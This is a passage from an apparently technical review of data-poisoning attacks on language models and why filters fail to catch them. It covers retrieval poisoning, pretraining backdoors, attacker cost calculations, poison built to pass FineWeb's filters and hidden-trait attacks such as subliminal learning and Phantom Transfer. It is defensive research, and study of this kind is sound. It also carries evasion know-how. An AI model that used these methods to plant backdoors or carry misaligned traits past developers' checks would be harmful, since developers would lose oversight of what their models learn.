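Qian compared four filters on three attacks: an older one that uses machine-optimised strings, a version of PoisonedRAG, and *SilentRetrieval*, which uses fluent passages. The table shows the share of planted passages that each filter caught.

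| Filter | Optimised strings | PoisonedRAG | *SilentRetrieval* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 50 | 94.2% | 78.6% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4 as a judge | 89.3% | 71.4% | 14.2% |
| Simplified RAGuard | 67.8% | 52.3% | 34.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 72.4% | 58.9% | 31.6% |

The perplexity filter caught most PoisonedRAG passages in Qian's test but none in Kumar and Sahaym's, probably because the two tests used different versions of the attack. Qian's version had an average perplexity of 413, which suggests it contained optimised strings, while Kumar and Sahaym used the fluent passages. A detection rate for PoisonedRAG is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was tested.

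Qian gives no false-positive rates, but the rate for perplexity can be estimated. About 5% of clean passages in Natural Questions scored above 48.6, so slightly fewer would score above the threshold of 50. Catching 8.7% of the poison at that rate is only a little better than removing passages at random. The simplified RAGuard caught 34.2% of the poison, which could be useful if it removed 1% of clean passages but worthless if it removed a third. Qian also trained this version on examples of the older attack, whereas the original needs no examples of poison, so the result is weak evidence of how well the original works.

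A reranker, which reads the question together with each passage and reorders the passages, gave modest protection, reducing the share of *SilentRetrieval* passages in the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%. When Qian optimised the passages against the same reranker, the share rose to 79.4%. Jung and colleagues found rerankers less useful against passages that repeat the question, because the repetition makes those passages look more relevant.

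Thornton does report detection at fixed false-positive rates. One method in *Semantic Chameleon* watches which questions each document answers over time, instead of judging one question's results. It calculates

$$\mathrm{QPD}(d) = \frac{f_{\text{sensitive}}(d)}{f_{\text{sensitive}}(d) + f_{\text{benign}}(d)},$$

where the two frequencies are how often the system retrieves document $d$ for sensitive and for harmless questions. A planted document that appears only for questions about bypassing a login would score close to 1. An honest article about login security might too, and the operator has to decide in advance which questions are sensitive. The other method scores documents by how rare their words are in the corpus.

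| Method | Clean documents flagged | Poison found in the security forum | Poison found in Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval pattern (QPD) | 0.01% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| Rare words | 0.1% | 66.7% | 100% |

Both methods did better on Wikipedia, where the planted documents' security vocabulary stood out. The two rows aren't directly comparable, because the rare-word method was allowed ten times as many false positives.

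Thornton calls these results exploratory. Every detection rate is a multiple of one sixth, so the test may have included as few as six planted documents. Two of the paper's figures also conflict. Flagging 0.1% of the forum's 67,941 documents means about 68 false alarms, and finding two thirds of the planted documents with that many false alarms gives an F1 score of at least 0.05. Yet Thornton reports a best F1 score of 0.010 for rare words on the forum.

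## False alarms when poison is rare

Thornton's rare-word method raised about 68 false alarms in a search for perhaps six planted documents. The problem is much worse in a pretraining corpus, where a few hundred poisoned documents may be mixed in with hundreds of millions of clean ones.

### The sum for a pretraining corpus

The largest models that Souly and colleagues trained saw 260 billion tokens, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to give them a backdoor. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per document, that corpus has 260 million documents. Suppose a filter has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 225 of the poisoned documents and about 2.6 million clean ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is

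$$\frac{225}{225 + 2{,}600{,}000} \approx 0.000087,$$

or about one in 11,600. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the documents is poisoned, and the filter has true-positive rate $t$ and false-positive rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1 - \pi) f}.$$

Catching more poison hardly raises the share of flags that are correct. Even if the filter caught all of it ($t$ = 100%), only about one flag in 10,400 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate $f$ would have to fall below one in a million, and a developer would need several million documents known to be clean to confirm that rate.

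The assumed rates are also optimistic. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on poisoned examples for three benchmark tasks, with the false-positive rate capped at 5%. The filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned exam questions and none of the poisoned examples in the other two tasks. A filter that caught 2.8% of the poisoned documents in the corpus above and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones would remove 7 poisoned documents and 13 million clean ones.

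### Removing the flagged documents or reading them

If the developer deletes everything the 90% filter flags, the corpus shrinks by 1%. Pretraining pipelines already discard far more. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran two standard cleaning pipelines on text from Common Crawl. One left 13% of the tokens, and the other, which added deduplication and a quality classifier, left 2.1%.

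Even a crude filter can leave a model with little visible harm. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a keyword list to remove most references to AI systems, including nearly all negative portrayals, from a corpus. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and models trained on the filtered data had capability scores comparable to those of the other models in the study. However, the researchers replaced the removed documents with others from the same corpus, so they did not test the effect of training on less text. They also thought the list was too imprecise for a production model.

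Results from Mohri and colleagues suggest that discarding clean text can hurt a model. They trained models of different sizes on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample gave the best results after many passes through the data. They estimate that the same could happen with a 240-trillion-token crawl at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly 50 million times what Souly and colleagues' largest models needed. Losing 1% of clean text therefore probably does little harm for now.

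Their larger models also coped well with documents made of random strings, but those strings shared no trigger from which a model could learn a backdoor.

Checking the 2.6 million flags by hand is impractical. At one minute each, they would take one person more than 20 years of full-time work. A hundred reviewers could finish in about 11 weeks, but each would see a poisoned document only about once every five weeks and would still have to recognise it.

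A language model could read the list instead, as a second filter. If it had the same error rates as the first filter and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 200 poisoned documents and 26,000 clean ones on the list. A third such filter would leave 182 poisoned documents and 260 clean ones, which people could read in a day.

Real filters are unlikely to do this well, because a clean document that is unusual in one way is often unusual in others. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for captioned images that combines six measurements. On one poison-free collection, the filter removed 5% of the examples overall, but 43% of those that ranked high on at least three measurements. The pattern did not hold everywhere, but where it does, a second filter will repeat many of the first one's false alarms.

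### What a filter costs the attacker

An attacker doesn't care how many clean documents the developer loses, only how many poisoned ones get through. If a filter catches a share $t$ of them, an attacker who places $m$ documents can expect $m(1 - t)$ to survive. For $n$ to survive, the attacker must therefore place

$$m = \frac{n}{1 - t}.$$

| Share of poison caught | Documents to place for 250 to survive | Cost factor |
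|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 257 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 500 | 2 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 10 |
| 99% | 25,000 | 100 |

Raising the share of poisoned documents that a filter catches from 90% to 99% means an attacker must place ten times as many, on average, to get the same number through. Going from no filter to one that catches 90% has the same effect. To be 95% sure of getting 250 documents past a 90% filter, an attacker would need to place about 2,800.

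Graf and colleagues make the same calculation for web comments, dividing the number of documents needed by the chance that each one reaches the corpus. A comment on a random page has a 0.13% chance, so getting 250 into the corpus would take about 190,000 attempts. An attacker who chose only pages with comments would need about 6,300, and an extra filter that caught 90% would raise this to 63,000. A program can post that many, though moderators might notice, but a contractor hired to write 500 examples can't make up for such a filter by submitting 5,000.

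The formula is a good guide when the filter catches each document roughly independently. It can be far off when the attacker makes every document from one template. Suppose "90%" means the filter always catches nine templates out of ten and never catches the tenth. An attacker who uses the tenth needs only 250 documents, while one who uses any of the others gets nothing through, however many they place. Many filters are public, so an attacker may be able to find out in advance whether a template gets through.

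The quality classifier that Bouaziz and colleagues tried rated all of their planted documents as low quality, so planting more would not have helped the attacker. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt a crawler trap, a site that feeds crawlers endless generated pages, and varied only the format of the pages. Depending on the format, between 0% and 91.9% of the pages passed the filters of FineWeb, a public pretraining corpus. At 91.9%, an attacker would need 272 pages for 250 to pass.

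The same study includes a small real-world check of the formula. In 2025, two of the crawls behind FineWeb captured 36 pages from Nepenthes, another crawler trap. Zhang and colleagues ran later captures from the same site through their copy of FineWeb's filters, and 3% passed, so about one of the 36 should have passed too. They searched more than 443 million documents in the released corpus and found one Nepenthes page. One page is too few to confirm the rate, but it shows that such text can reach a finished corpus.

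### Fine-tuning sets and retrieved passages

The same filter is far more useful where poison is more common. The table applies the 90% and 1% rates to the pretraining corpus, to a fine-tuning set with 100 poisoned examples, and to ten passages retrieved for a question that an attacker has targeted by planting five passages. Fractions in the table are averages over many such questions.

| | Pretraining corpus | Fine-tuning set | Retrieved passages |
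|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 260 million | 5,000 | 10 |
| Poisoned | 250 | 100 | 5 |
| Poisoned and flagged | 225 | 90 | 4.5 |
| Clean and flagged | 2.6 million | 49 | 0.05 |
| Flags that are right | 0.009% | 65% | 99% |

One person could read the 139 flagged fine-tuning examples in an afternoon. Removing them all would leave 10 poisoned examples, well below the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed for their German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. A clean set of the same size would produce only about 50 flags, so a count of 139 also suggests that the set has been poisoned.

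In practice the filter may be much weaker. The best detector in Furukawa and Oprea's test had a false-positive rate of about 1.3%, close to the assumed 1%, but caught only 39% of the poison. Even so, 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, because about one in 50 of all the examples was poisoned. On the pretraining corpus, only about one in 35,000 flagged examples would be poisoned. Reading the flagged examples also helps only if the reader can recognize poison, and Furukawa and Oprea's examples were ordinary requests for mathematics questions.

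The 99% figure for retrieved passages applies only to questions an attacker has targeted. If one question in 1,000 is targeted, the filter will flag about 100 clean passages for every 4 or 5 planted ones, so only about 4% of its flags will be correct. Nobody has time to review the flagged passages before the system answers, so the filter has to remove them automatically. About one in ten untargeted questions will lose a clean passage, which matters only if no other passage contains the answer.

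Planting ten times as many passages doesn't help an attacker if the system fetches only ten and doesn't replace those the filter removes. If the filter catches each of the five planted passages independently, at least one gets through 41% of the time. Based on the success rates Zou and colleagues measured with one to four planted texts among five, the attack would then work roughly 22% of the time. It nearly always worked when all five texts were planted. But passages written to the same pattern are likely to pass or fail together. If they do, all five would get through 10% of the time.

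### Who bears the false alarms

Anomaly filters remove rare text, most of which is rare for innocent reasons, so losing 1% of a corpus to them matters more than losing 1% spread evenly. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, using their filter for removing junk, which scores a document by how common its tokens are in the whole corpus. In one test, it flagged the 5% of documents with the highest scores and the 5% with the lowest.

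The researchers mixed Turkish text into an English corpus. With one part Turkish to 100 parts English, the filter flagged 50% of the Turkish documents. At ten parts it flagged 24%, and at equal amounts 13%. When they used Chinese instead, the filter flagged nearly all the Chinese documents at one part to 100, but only about 10% above 20 parts. The researchers see the higher rate for rare languages as an advantage, since a model can't learn a language from a few scattered pages. For a developer looking for poison, though, the same page can look suspicious or normal depending on how much similar text the corpus contains.

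Average test scores can hide such losses. Seo and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered halves of a 6-billion-token corpus and compared them on 20 benchmarks, where a score of zero is no better than guessing. A perplexity filter raised the average from 5.8 to 8.2 but lowered the score for symbolic problems, such as mathematics and code, from 13.2 to 7.9. The researchers suspect that it removed small but valuable amounts of mathematical and programming text. Their own filter lowered that score less, to 11.1. They suggest including more text of a scarce kind when counting how common each token is, but this works only for the kinds a developer thinks to protect.

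Filters also tend to remove text written in dialect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) compared how 16 language, toxicity and quality filters scored web pages in African American Language and in the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the African American Language. The dialect made up 0.18% of documents in a lightly filtered corpus and 0.0009% in one that kept only educational text. These shares are uncertain because a program identified the dialect. When speakers of African American Language checked a sample from C4, they found no features of the dialect in more than half of the texts.

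Filters for offensive content also make uneven mistakes. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) studied web sentences that at least one of four such filters had flagged. Among these, the word list used for C4 had flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs showed a small difference in the opposite direction. In a sample of 500 sentences, two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text the filters had flagged, but the sample was deliberately chosen to include many cases on which the automated systems disagreed.

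Filters can remove genuine specialist writing more often than the poison that imitates it. Zhang and colleagues ran 2,000 pages of genuine technical documentation through the FineWeb filters, and 0.3% passed, compared with 13% of the prose from Poison Fountain, most of which is written as technical documentation. A rule requiring most words to contain a letter accounted for most of the removals of Poison Fountain's text, and it removed real documentation even more often.

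New topics pose a similar problem. If a disease gets its name in March and the reference data ends in February, every page that uses the name contains a word missing from that data. Filtering out the first few hundred pages could remove the only early accounts by doctors and patients. A developer could relax the filter for new words, but that would also let in planted claims, which do best when little else has been written about a topic.

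## Poison that looks like clean data

The calculations above are for a filter that catches 90% of the poison and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents. Some kinds of poison make such a filter impossible, because honest writers produce the same text almost as often as the attacker does.

### The most any filter can catch

Suppose a company buys answers to the prompt "Name a drink", and a dishonest contractor uses a model with a hidden pro-Britain bias to write them. The invented figures below compare the contractor's answers with honest ones.

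| Answer | Share of clean answers | Share of poisoned answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 40% | 36% | −4 points |
| Water | 25% | 24% | −1 point |
| Tea | 20% | 26% | +6 points |
| Juice | 15% | 14% | −1 point |

The total variation distance between the two columns is the sum of the differences in the rows where the poisoned share is higher. The poisoned share is higher only for tea, by 6 percentage points, so the distance is 0.06. The distance is 0 for identical columns and 1 for columns with no answers in common.

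A filter's true-positive rate cannot exceed its false-positive rate by more than this distance. To see why, let $p(x)$ be the share of poisoned documents with the text $x$, let $q(x)$ be the share of clean ones, and let $a(x)$ be the probability that the filter flags $x$. Then

$$\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR} = \sum_x a(x)\,[p(x) - q(x)] \;\le \sum_{x:\,p(x) > q(x)} [p(x) - q(x)] = \mathrm{TV}(p, q).$$

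The inequality holds because $a(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. The sum is largest when the filter always flags texts that are more common in the poison than in the clean data and never flags the rest. In that case, the sum equals the distance.

In the example, that means removing every answer of "tea", which catches 26% of the poison and loses 20% of the clean answers. If the company will accept only a 5% false-positive rate, the best it can do is remove a quarter of the tea answers at random, which catches 6.5% of the poison. The filter that catches 90% of the poison with a 1% false-positive rate would need a distance of at least 0.89 between the poison and the clean data.

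*ASSET* (2023), a paper on detecting backdoors, uses an equivalent result to argue that a perfect detector exists if poisoned documents never occur naturally, because the distance is then 1. Much odd-string poison meets this condition, since honest writers don't use an attacker's invented code word. A false claim can also meet it. Almost no honest page says that the ferry stopped in 2003, so a rule that removed pages with that date would work very well. But to choose that rule, a developer would have to know the true date, which the result doesn't provide. With hidden-trait poison, the distance itself may be small, in which case even full knowledge of the attack wouldn't help a filter that reads one example at a time.

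### Why a whole dataset can still look different

Small differences become visible in a large collection. Suppose a word normally appears in 1.0% of examples, and a new set of 52,000 contains it in 1.2%. The company would expect 520 examples with the word but finds 624. If the examples are independent, the expected count has a standard deviation of about 22.7, so the excess is

$$z = \frac{624 - 520}{\sqrt{52{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99}} \approx 4.6$$

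standard deviations. Chance alone would produce an excess that large about once in 400,000 tries. Yet an example with the word is barely more suspicious than one without it, and the test doesn't say which of the 624 to remove. About 520 of them would probably have been there anyway.

The word-frequency filter described earlier would probably miss this word, because it flags words with a high ratio between the two datasets, and this word's ratio is only 1.2. Such filters are better suited to catching a rare word that has become much more common than a common word whose frequency has risen slightly.

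The calculation also treats the normal rate as known. If the company had estimated it from another 52,000 examples, the uncertainty in that estimate would lower $z$ to about 3.1. A company that tested 20,000 words would then expect about 20 to score that high by chance. The test would also be weaker if only a tenth of the examples came from the attacker, because the word's overall rate would be 1.02% and $z$ about 0.5.

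*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proves a general version of the same point. The number of samples needed to tell two distributions apart is at least proportional to one divided by their total variation distance, and in practice it can be much higher. In the drinks example, one divided by 0.06 is about 17, but it would take about 400 answers for the excess of tea to reach three standard deviations. The paper also proves that an attacker can make the two distributions indistinguishable by changing a share of the samples equal to the distance between them. For the word in the example, that share is about 104 of 52,000.

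A developer who knows that a dataset differs may still not know which end of a score to cut. In its tests on captioned images, *TraceGuard* measured how close each caption lay to its nearest neighbours. For two attacks, the poisoned captions as a group scored clearly differently from the clean ones, but in the opposite direction from the one the filter treated as suspicious, so a filter based on this score would have removed clean captions first.

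A theoretical result is more promising for dataset-level tests than for filters. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) proves that a poisoned item cannot be exchangeable with clean data, meaning that swapping it with a clean item must change the probability of the whole collection. The proof does not rule out poisoned items that each follow the same distribution as clean ones, and filters fail on such items.

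### Poison placed within a filter's limits

The distance limits every possible filter, but attackers usually need to get past only the ones in use. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to do this in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They used linear classifiers, which sort examples into two groups, and five anomaly filters. Two filters measured distance from the average of each group. The other three measured distance from the nearest neighbours, the classifier's loss on each example, and departure from the main directions of the data. Each filter removed the most unusual 5% of each group.

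Koh and colleagues tested poisoning attacks against five filters and scored each attack against the filter that resisted it best. With 3% poisoned data, the error rate of an email spam detector rose from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier rose from 12% to 29%. Older attacks, designed without filters in mind, failed against the same five filters.

The anomaly filters missed the poisoned examples partly because the examples made one another look normal. A nearest-neighbour filter flags isolated examples, but poisoned examples in a small, similar group have close neighbours. A loss filter flags examples that the model fits badly, but the model had trained on the poison and could fit it well. Anomaly filters work best on errors that arise independently, and an attacker can coordinate the poisoned examples.

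The filters were still useful. The one that limited each example's distance from the average was essential, because without it an attacker could have moved the classifier as far as they liked. The attack had no appreciable effect on the task of telling handwritten ones from sevens. The attacker in these experiments also had unusual advantages, including a copy of the clean data, the test questions and full knowledge of how the defender trained the model. The text classifiers used only word counts, so a person reading the poisoned examples might have found them strange.

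### Backdoors and natural features

Some backdoors are hard to define, let alone detect. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection, and kept the correct label "cat". Every poisoned image was a plausible picture of a cat in a hat, but the trained model was more likely to predict "cat" when a picture of something else included a hat.

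They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", whatever else the picture showed, even though nobody had planted this trigger. Similar associations exist in text. Many models will presumably continue "Once upon a time" as a fairy tale, because that is how the phrase appears in their training data. Statistically, the phrase works much like a planted trigger, and the only difference is the purpose of whoever wrote the documents.

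Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors without assumptions is ill-defined. Spectral signatures, SPECTRE and activation clustering all assume that poisoned and clean examples separate in a model's internal representations. Other methods assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples don't improve the model's performance on clean ones. An attacker who knows which assumption a method makes can try to violate it.

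Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k),$$

where $g(k)$ measures how well a model does on examples with the feature after training on $k$ other examples that have it. The appeal of this assumption is that a backdoor has to be strong to work. If some natural feature is stronger, an attacker could use that one instead, and a filter would have no reason to prefer the planted one.

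In tests of eight attacks on CIFAR-10's small photographs, removing the highest-scoring examples brought accuracy on pictures with the trigger to between 83% and 85%, within one point of accuracy on clean pictures. Spectral signatures matched this in two of the eight tests, but left accuracy on pictures with the trigger at 31% or lower in three. An older method, which assumes that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones, did equally well in six tests and lost less accuracy on clean pictures.

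The method required training 100,000 models for each attack, which is infeasible for large language models. In one test, the assumption also failed at first because there was so much poison that an extra example made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The researchers fixed this by training on smaller samples, but they could check the scores against a list of the poisoned images, which a real defender wouldn't have.

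Later theory supports the pessimistic half of their argument. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, proves that in a simplified model of neural networks, poison can stay effective while one kind of statistical trace shrinks towards zero. This trace appears in how sharply the model's error changes as its input changes, not in the embeddings that the spectral signatures method examines. In experiments on image classifiers, attacks began to work at doses too low for the trace to be visible.

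Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that any defence that judges a language model's fine-tuning examples one at a time is fundamentally limited, because an attack can consist entirely of examples that are harmless on their own.

### Subliminal learning

The experiment described earlier, in which number sequences passed on a liking for cats, is a case of subliminal learning, an effect Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) defines it as the transfer of a trait from a "teacher" model to a "student" through data that doesn't legibly contain the trait. The trait can be harmful, since Cloud and colleagues also transferred misaligned behaviour.

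Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, warn that standard checks of the training data would not catch the signal. The dataset as a whole can still be very informative, however. Hu and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the teacher model's hidden instruction fits such a dataset better than any other instruction, and they used this result to recover the trait in 18 of 20 tests.

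The original version has a serious weakness as an attack. It works most consistently when the teacher and student come from the same base model, so an attacker would have to know which model a developer planned to train. Cloud and colleagues found almost no effect when they trained Qwen on data from GPT-4o.

### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026, later revised), Draganov and colleagues set out to remove that weakness. The paper is the most direct comparison of filters on hidden-trait poison, because they ran the same datasets through keyword rules, word counts, model judges, embedding filters and paraphrasing.

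A teacher model with a hidden bias in favour of a target wrote short answers to everyday requests from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 fine-tuning examples. The four targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom. The researchers removed every example that matched any of about 100 patterns for the target, including indirect references. A model judge then scored each remaining example three times for positive sentiment towards the target, and the researchers discarded it if any score was above zero. The data had therefore already been through a keyword filter before the tests of other defences began.

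They trained four student models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Google's Gemma 3 and the openly documented OLMo 2) on the remaining data. They then asked each student 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country" and counted how often it named the target. Over 32 training runs with two teachers, the students named the target 51% of the time on average, compared with 0.25% after training on clean answers.

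The filters were tested under two conditions: basic, with no information about the attack, and informed, with information that no real developer would have. In the informed condition, the word-frequency filter compared the data with a clean copy of the dataset, and the judge, GPT-5.1-mini, was given the name of the target and a description of the attack. The table shows the share of poisoned examples that each filter flagged in the data written by Gemma 3.

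| Filter | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, basic | 4.1% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Word frequency, informed | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Judge, basic | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Judge, informed | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 5.8% |

On a clean dataset, the basic word-frequency filter flagged 3.6% of examples and the basic judge flagged 7.8%. The word-frequency filter's true-positive rate was at most 1.5 percentage points above its false-positive rate. The basic judge flagged more of the clean data than of any poisoned set. Many of the examples that the word-frequency filter flagged for Catholicism contained computer code.

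Draganov and colleagues don't report how often the informed judge flagged clean data, so its 5.8% is harder to assess. Even with no false alarms, it would have missed at least 94% of the poison. However, the researchers had used the same model as a judge when they prepared the data, so it had already removed the examples it could detect most easily. Some of what it flagged afterwards was subtle. In the data about the United Kingdom, it flagged the equation of a straight line, perhaps because the answer used the letter c for the constant, as British textbooks do.

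### Attacks that the same filters caught

A filter that flags almost nothing might simply be broken. To rule this out, Draganov and colleagues ran the filters on other researchers' attacks.

| Attack | Filter version | Word frequency: poison caught | Judge: poison caught | Judge: clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with an invented trigger word | Basic | 100% | 100% | 6.0% |
| Facts that give a model Hitler's persona | Informed | 100% | 100% | 0.07% |
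| Examples about Israeli dishes | Informed | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Two reconstructed attacks from Davies and colleagues | Informed | Not tested | 100% | 0% |

The word-frequency filter flagged no clean examples in its three tests, and it found the invented trigger word without any advance information about it. The dishes show that a judge with the right information can catch poison that word counts miss entirely.

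For the attacks from Davies and colleagues, the judge was GPT-5, which received a full description of the attack and the key to its code. Its perfect score shows that the poison was recognisable to a judge with that information. The failure on *Phantom Transfer* is more striking because the judge there also knew the target and the method.

### Training on the filtered data

Draganov and colleagues then trained the four students on each filtered dataset. The next table shows how often the students named the target, averaged over all sixteen combinations of student and target.

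| Treatment of the poisoned data | Students naming the target |
|---|---|
| 10% of examples removed at random | 55.7% |
| Word frequency, basic | 51.6% |
| Word frequency, informed | 52.8% |
| Judge, basic | 53.3% |
| Judge, informed | 47.7% |
| Every answer paraphrased by another model | 35.9% |

Paraphrasing cut the average rate by about a third, to 35.9%, which is more than the "marginal reductions" the researchers describe. For Reagan in GPT-4.1 Mini, it cut the rate from 78% to 24%. But it was unreliable, since the same student named the United Kingdom more often after paraphrasing (52%) than after random removal (36%). The average after paraphrasing was also still far above the 0.25% for clean data.

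They tested the embedding filters only on GPT-4.1 Mini. They also trained a classifier on thousands of examples of the poison, sorted by target, and removed everything it didn't classify as clean.

| Target | No filter | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Isolation forest | Classifier trained on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 56% | 72% | 56% | 50% | 34% |
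| Reagan | 76% | 64% | 78% | 82% | 68% | 56% |
| Stalin | 65% | 49% | 65% | 57% | 76% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 46% | 30% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 36% |

Differences of ten points in this table mean little. Each figure comes from 50 questions, and removing a random 10% of the data lowered the United Kingdom's figure from 46% to 36%. None of the embedding filters came close to stopping the attack. The classifier stopped it for Stalin but left the other three figures well above zero.

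The classifier assigned 40% of held-out examples to the correct group out of five (the main text says roughly 30%), compared with 20% for guessing. The total variation distance between poisoned and clean text is therefore above zero. A dataset-level test might well detect the difference if the developer had clean answers to the same requests from the same teacher. With any other reference data, a change of author or style could produce a difference just as large.

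### How much the filter tests can show

Every training example in these experiments was poisoned, so the filters may look less effective than they would be in practice. A filter that caught 90% of the 52,000 examples would leave 5,200, all of them poisoned, and in another test 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended requests were enough to make Gemma 3 name the target more than half the time. The embedding filters also could not work as intended, because they look for a minority of examples that differ from the rest, and this dataset had no clean majority.

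The flag rates are better evidence because, at least for filters that use separate reference data, they don't depend on the proportion of poison in the data. They show that these filters could hardly distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones. If half the data had been poisoned, a filter that removed 90% of the poison and 1% of the clean examples would have cut the poisoned share from 50% to about 9%. A filter that removed 5.1% of the poison and 3.6% of the clean examples would have cut it only to 49.6%.

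Reducing the share of poisoned data would probably matter, because clean data weakens the attack. Draganov and colleagues conclude that success depends on this share, because two mixtures of different sizes, each with 40% poison, worked equally well. But in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026), a blog post about the work, they report that mixing poisoned answers to open-ended requests with an equal amount of clean data had no effect. If that holds for the mixtures with 40% poison, their results may have been equal because neither mixture had much effect.

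A version with a trigger did survive dilution. Although half of its 50,000 examples were clean, the students still favoured Catholicism more when a question mentioned Reagan. Neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing removed the effect. As with the agent backdoor described earlier, this may be because clean examples don't contain the trigger, so they counteract only a general preference. A commenter on the post pointed out that this would also explain why the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share in the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues. The reverse version, meant to produce praise for Reagan when Catholicism was mentioned, worked much less well.

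The strength of the attack is hard to predict. In a test with 30 public figures as targets, the largest student, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, named 11 of them at least 10 percentage points more often and showed no increase for 7. The increase was 54 points for Neil Armstrong and zero for Pablo Picasso. The attack also failed when GPT-4.1 was the teacher and Stalin was the target, perhaps because GPT-4.1 would not adopt the persona. Its students named Stalin at most 2% of the time.

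All the main datasets consisted of very short answers, often a few words. The students learned to answer briefly too, and the average length of GPT-4.1's replies fell from 273 characters to 33. A developer who wanted brief replies might welcome this, but the attack may not suit datasets meant to teach longer replies. Short answers also give a filter little text to judge. The researchers thought their examples looked harmless but did not formally test whether human reviewers could find a pattern in them.

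### What carries the preference

Nobody has identified what in these datasets passes on the preference. After an earlier post about the attack, readers pointed out that some examples still hinted at the target. For instance, the answers from the teacher model with a preference for Stalin often included phrases about forging ahead. Such hints could explain how the preference crossed between model families, but the effect remained after the informed judge removed anything it could connect with the target. Paraphrasing weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it, so exact wording can't be the whole explanation either.

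Draganov and colleagues also tried to make the preference more obvious. They altered a teacher's internal activity directly, in a direction associated with the target, and left the resulting answers unfiltered. Many answers openly praised the target or used its religious or political language, but they worked less well than the subtle datasets. Students trained on them usually named the target or something close to it less than 20% of the time.

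Researchers also disagree about how ordinary subliminal learning works, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reviews several explanations. One is that the signal lies at the points in a text where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different next tokens. Another is that the teacher's instruction acts as a single direction in its internal activity, which fine-tuning then builds into the student. Researchers have also disagreed about whether the effect requires a particular family of training algorithms.

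Hadley and Gultepe argue that the signal depends on structures in the weights that have nothing to do with meaning. When they added random noise to the teacher's and student's weights, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma models and 1.3 times as strong in Llama models. That kind of explanation fits *Phantom Transfer* poorly, because the preference passed from Gemma to GPT-4.1, and the two models don't share weights. Draganov and colleagues suggest instead that all language models learn similar associations between a subject and subtle habits of wording and framing. On this view, an admirer of Britain writes a story slightly differently from other writers, and a student trained on thousands of such answers picks up the admiration along with the habits. This would explain why open-ended requests transferred the preference best, since they give the teacher more freedom in how to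 answer.

The hypothesis doesn't yet help anyone build a filter. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, the researchers say a satisfactory account of the poison would let someone recognise a poisoned dataset without being told the target. They could not point to the poison even though they had chosen the target themselves.

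## Checks that use more than the document's text

A document's text doesn't show whether its claims are true, who wrote it, when it last changed, or how it would affect a model. Keyword filters and anomaly filters both work without this information. Some newer checks get it from reference works, editing records or a model trained on the data. Others use a language model to look for problems in the data.

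### Checking claims against a knowledge graph

Anyone who knows that a ferry stopped running in 1998 can reject a passage that gives the year as 2003. A knowledge graph stores facts like this in a form that a filter can use. Each entry links two things by a relation, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The filter extracts the relation stated in a sentence and flags the sentence if the graph doesn't contain that relation, however fluent the writing is.

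Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted medical misinformation in The Pile, a public training corpus, and then tested a check that uses more than the document's text in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that poisoning 0.001% of the training data increased harmful completions by 4.8%. Scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change, so a developer couldn't have used them to detect the poisoning.

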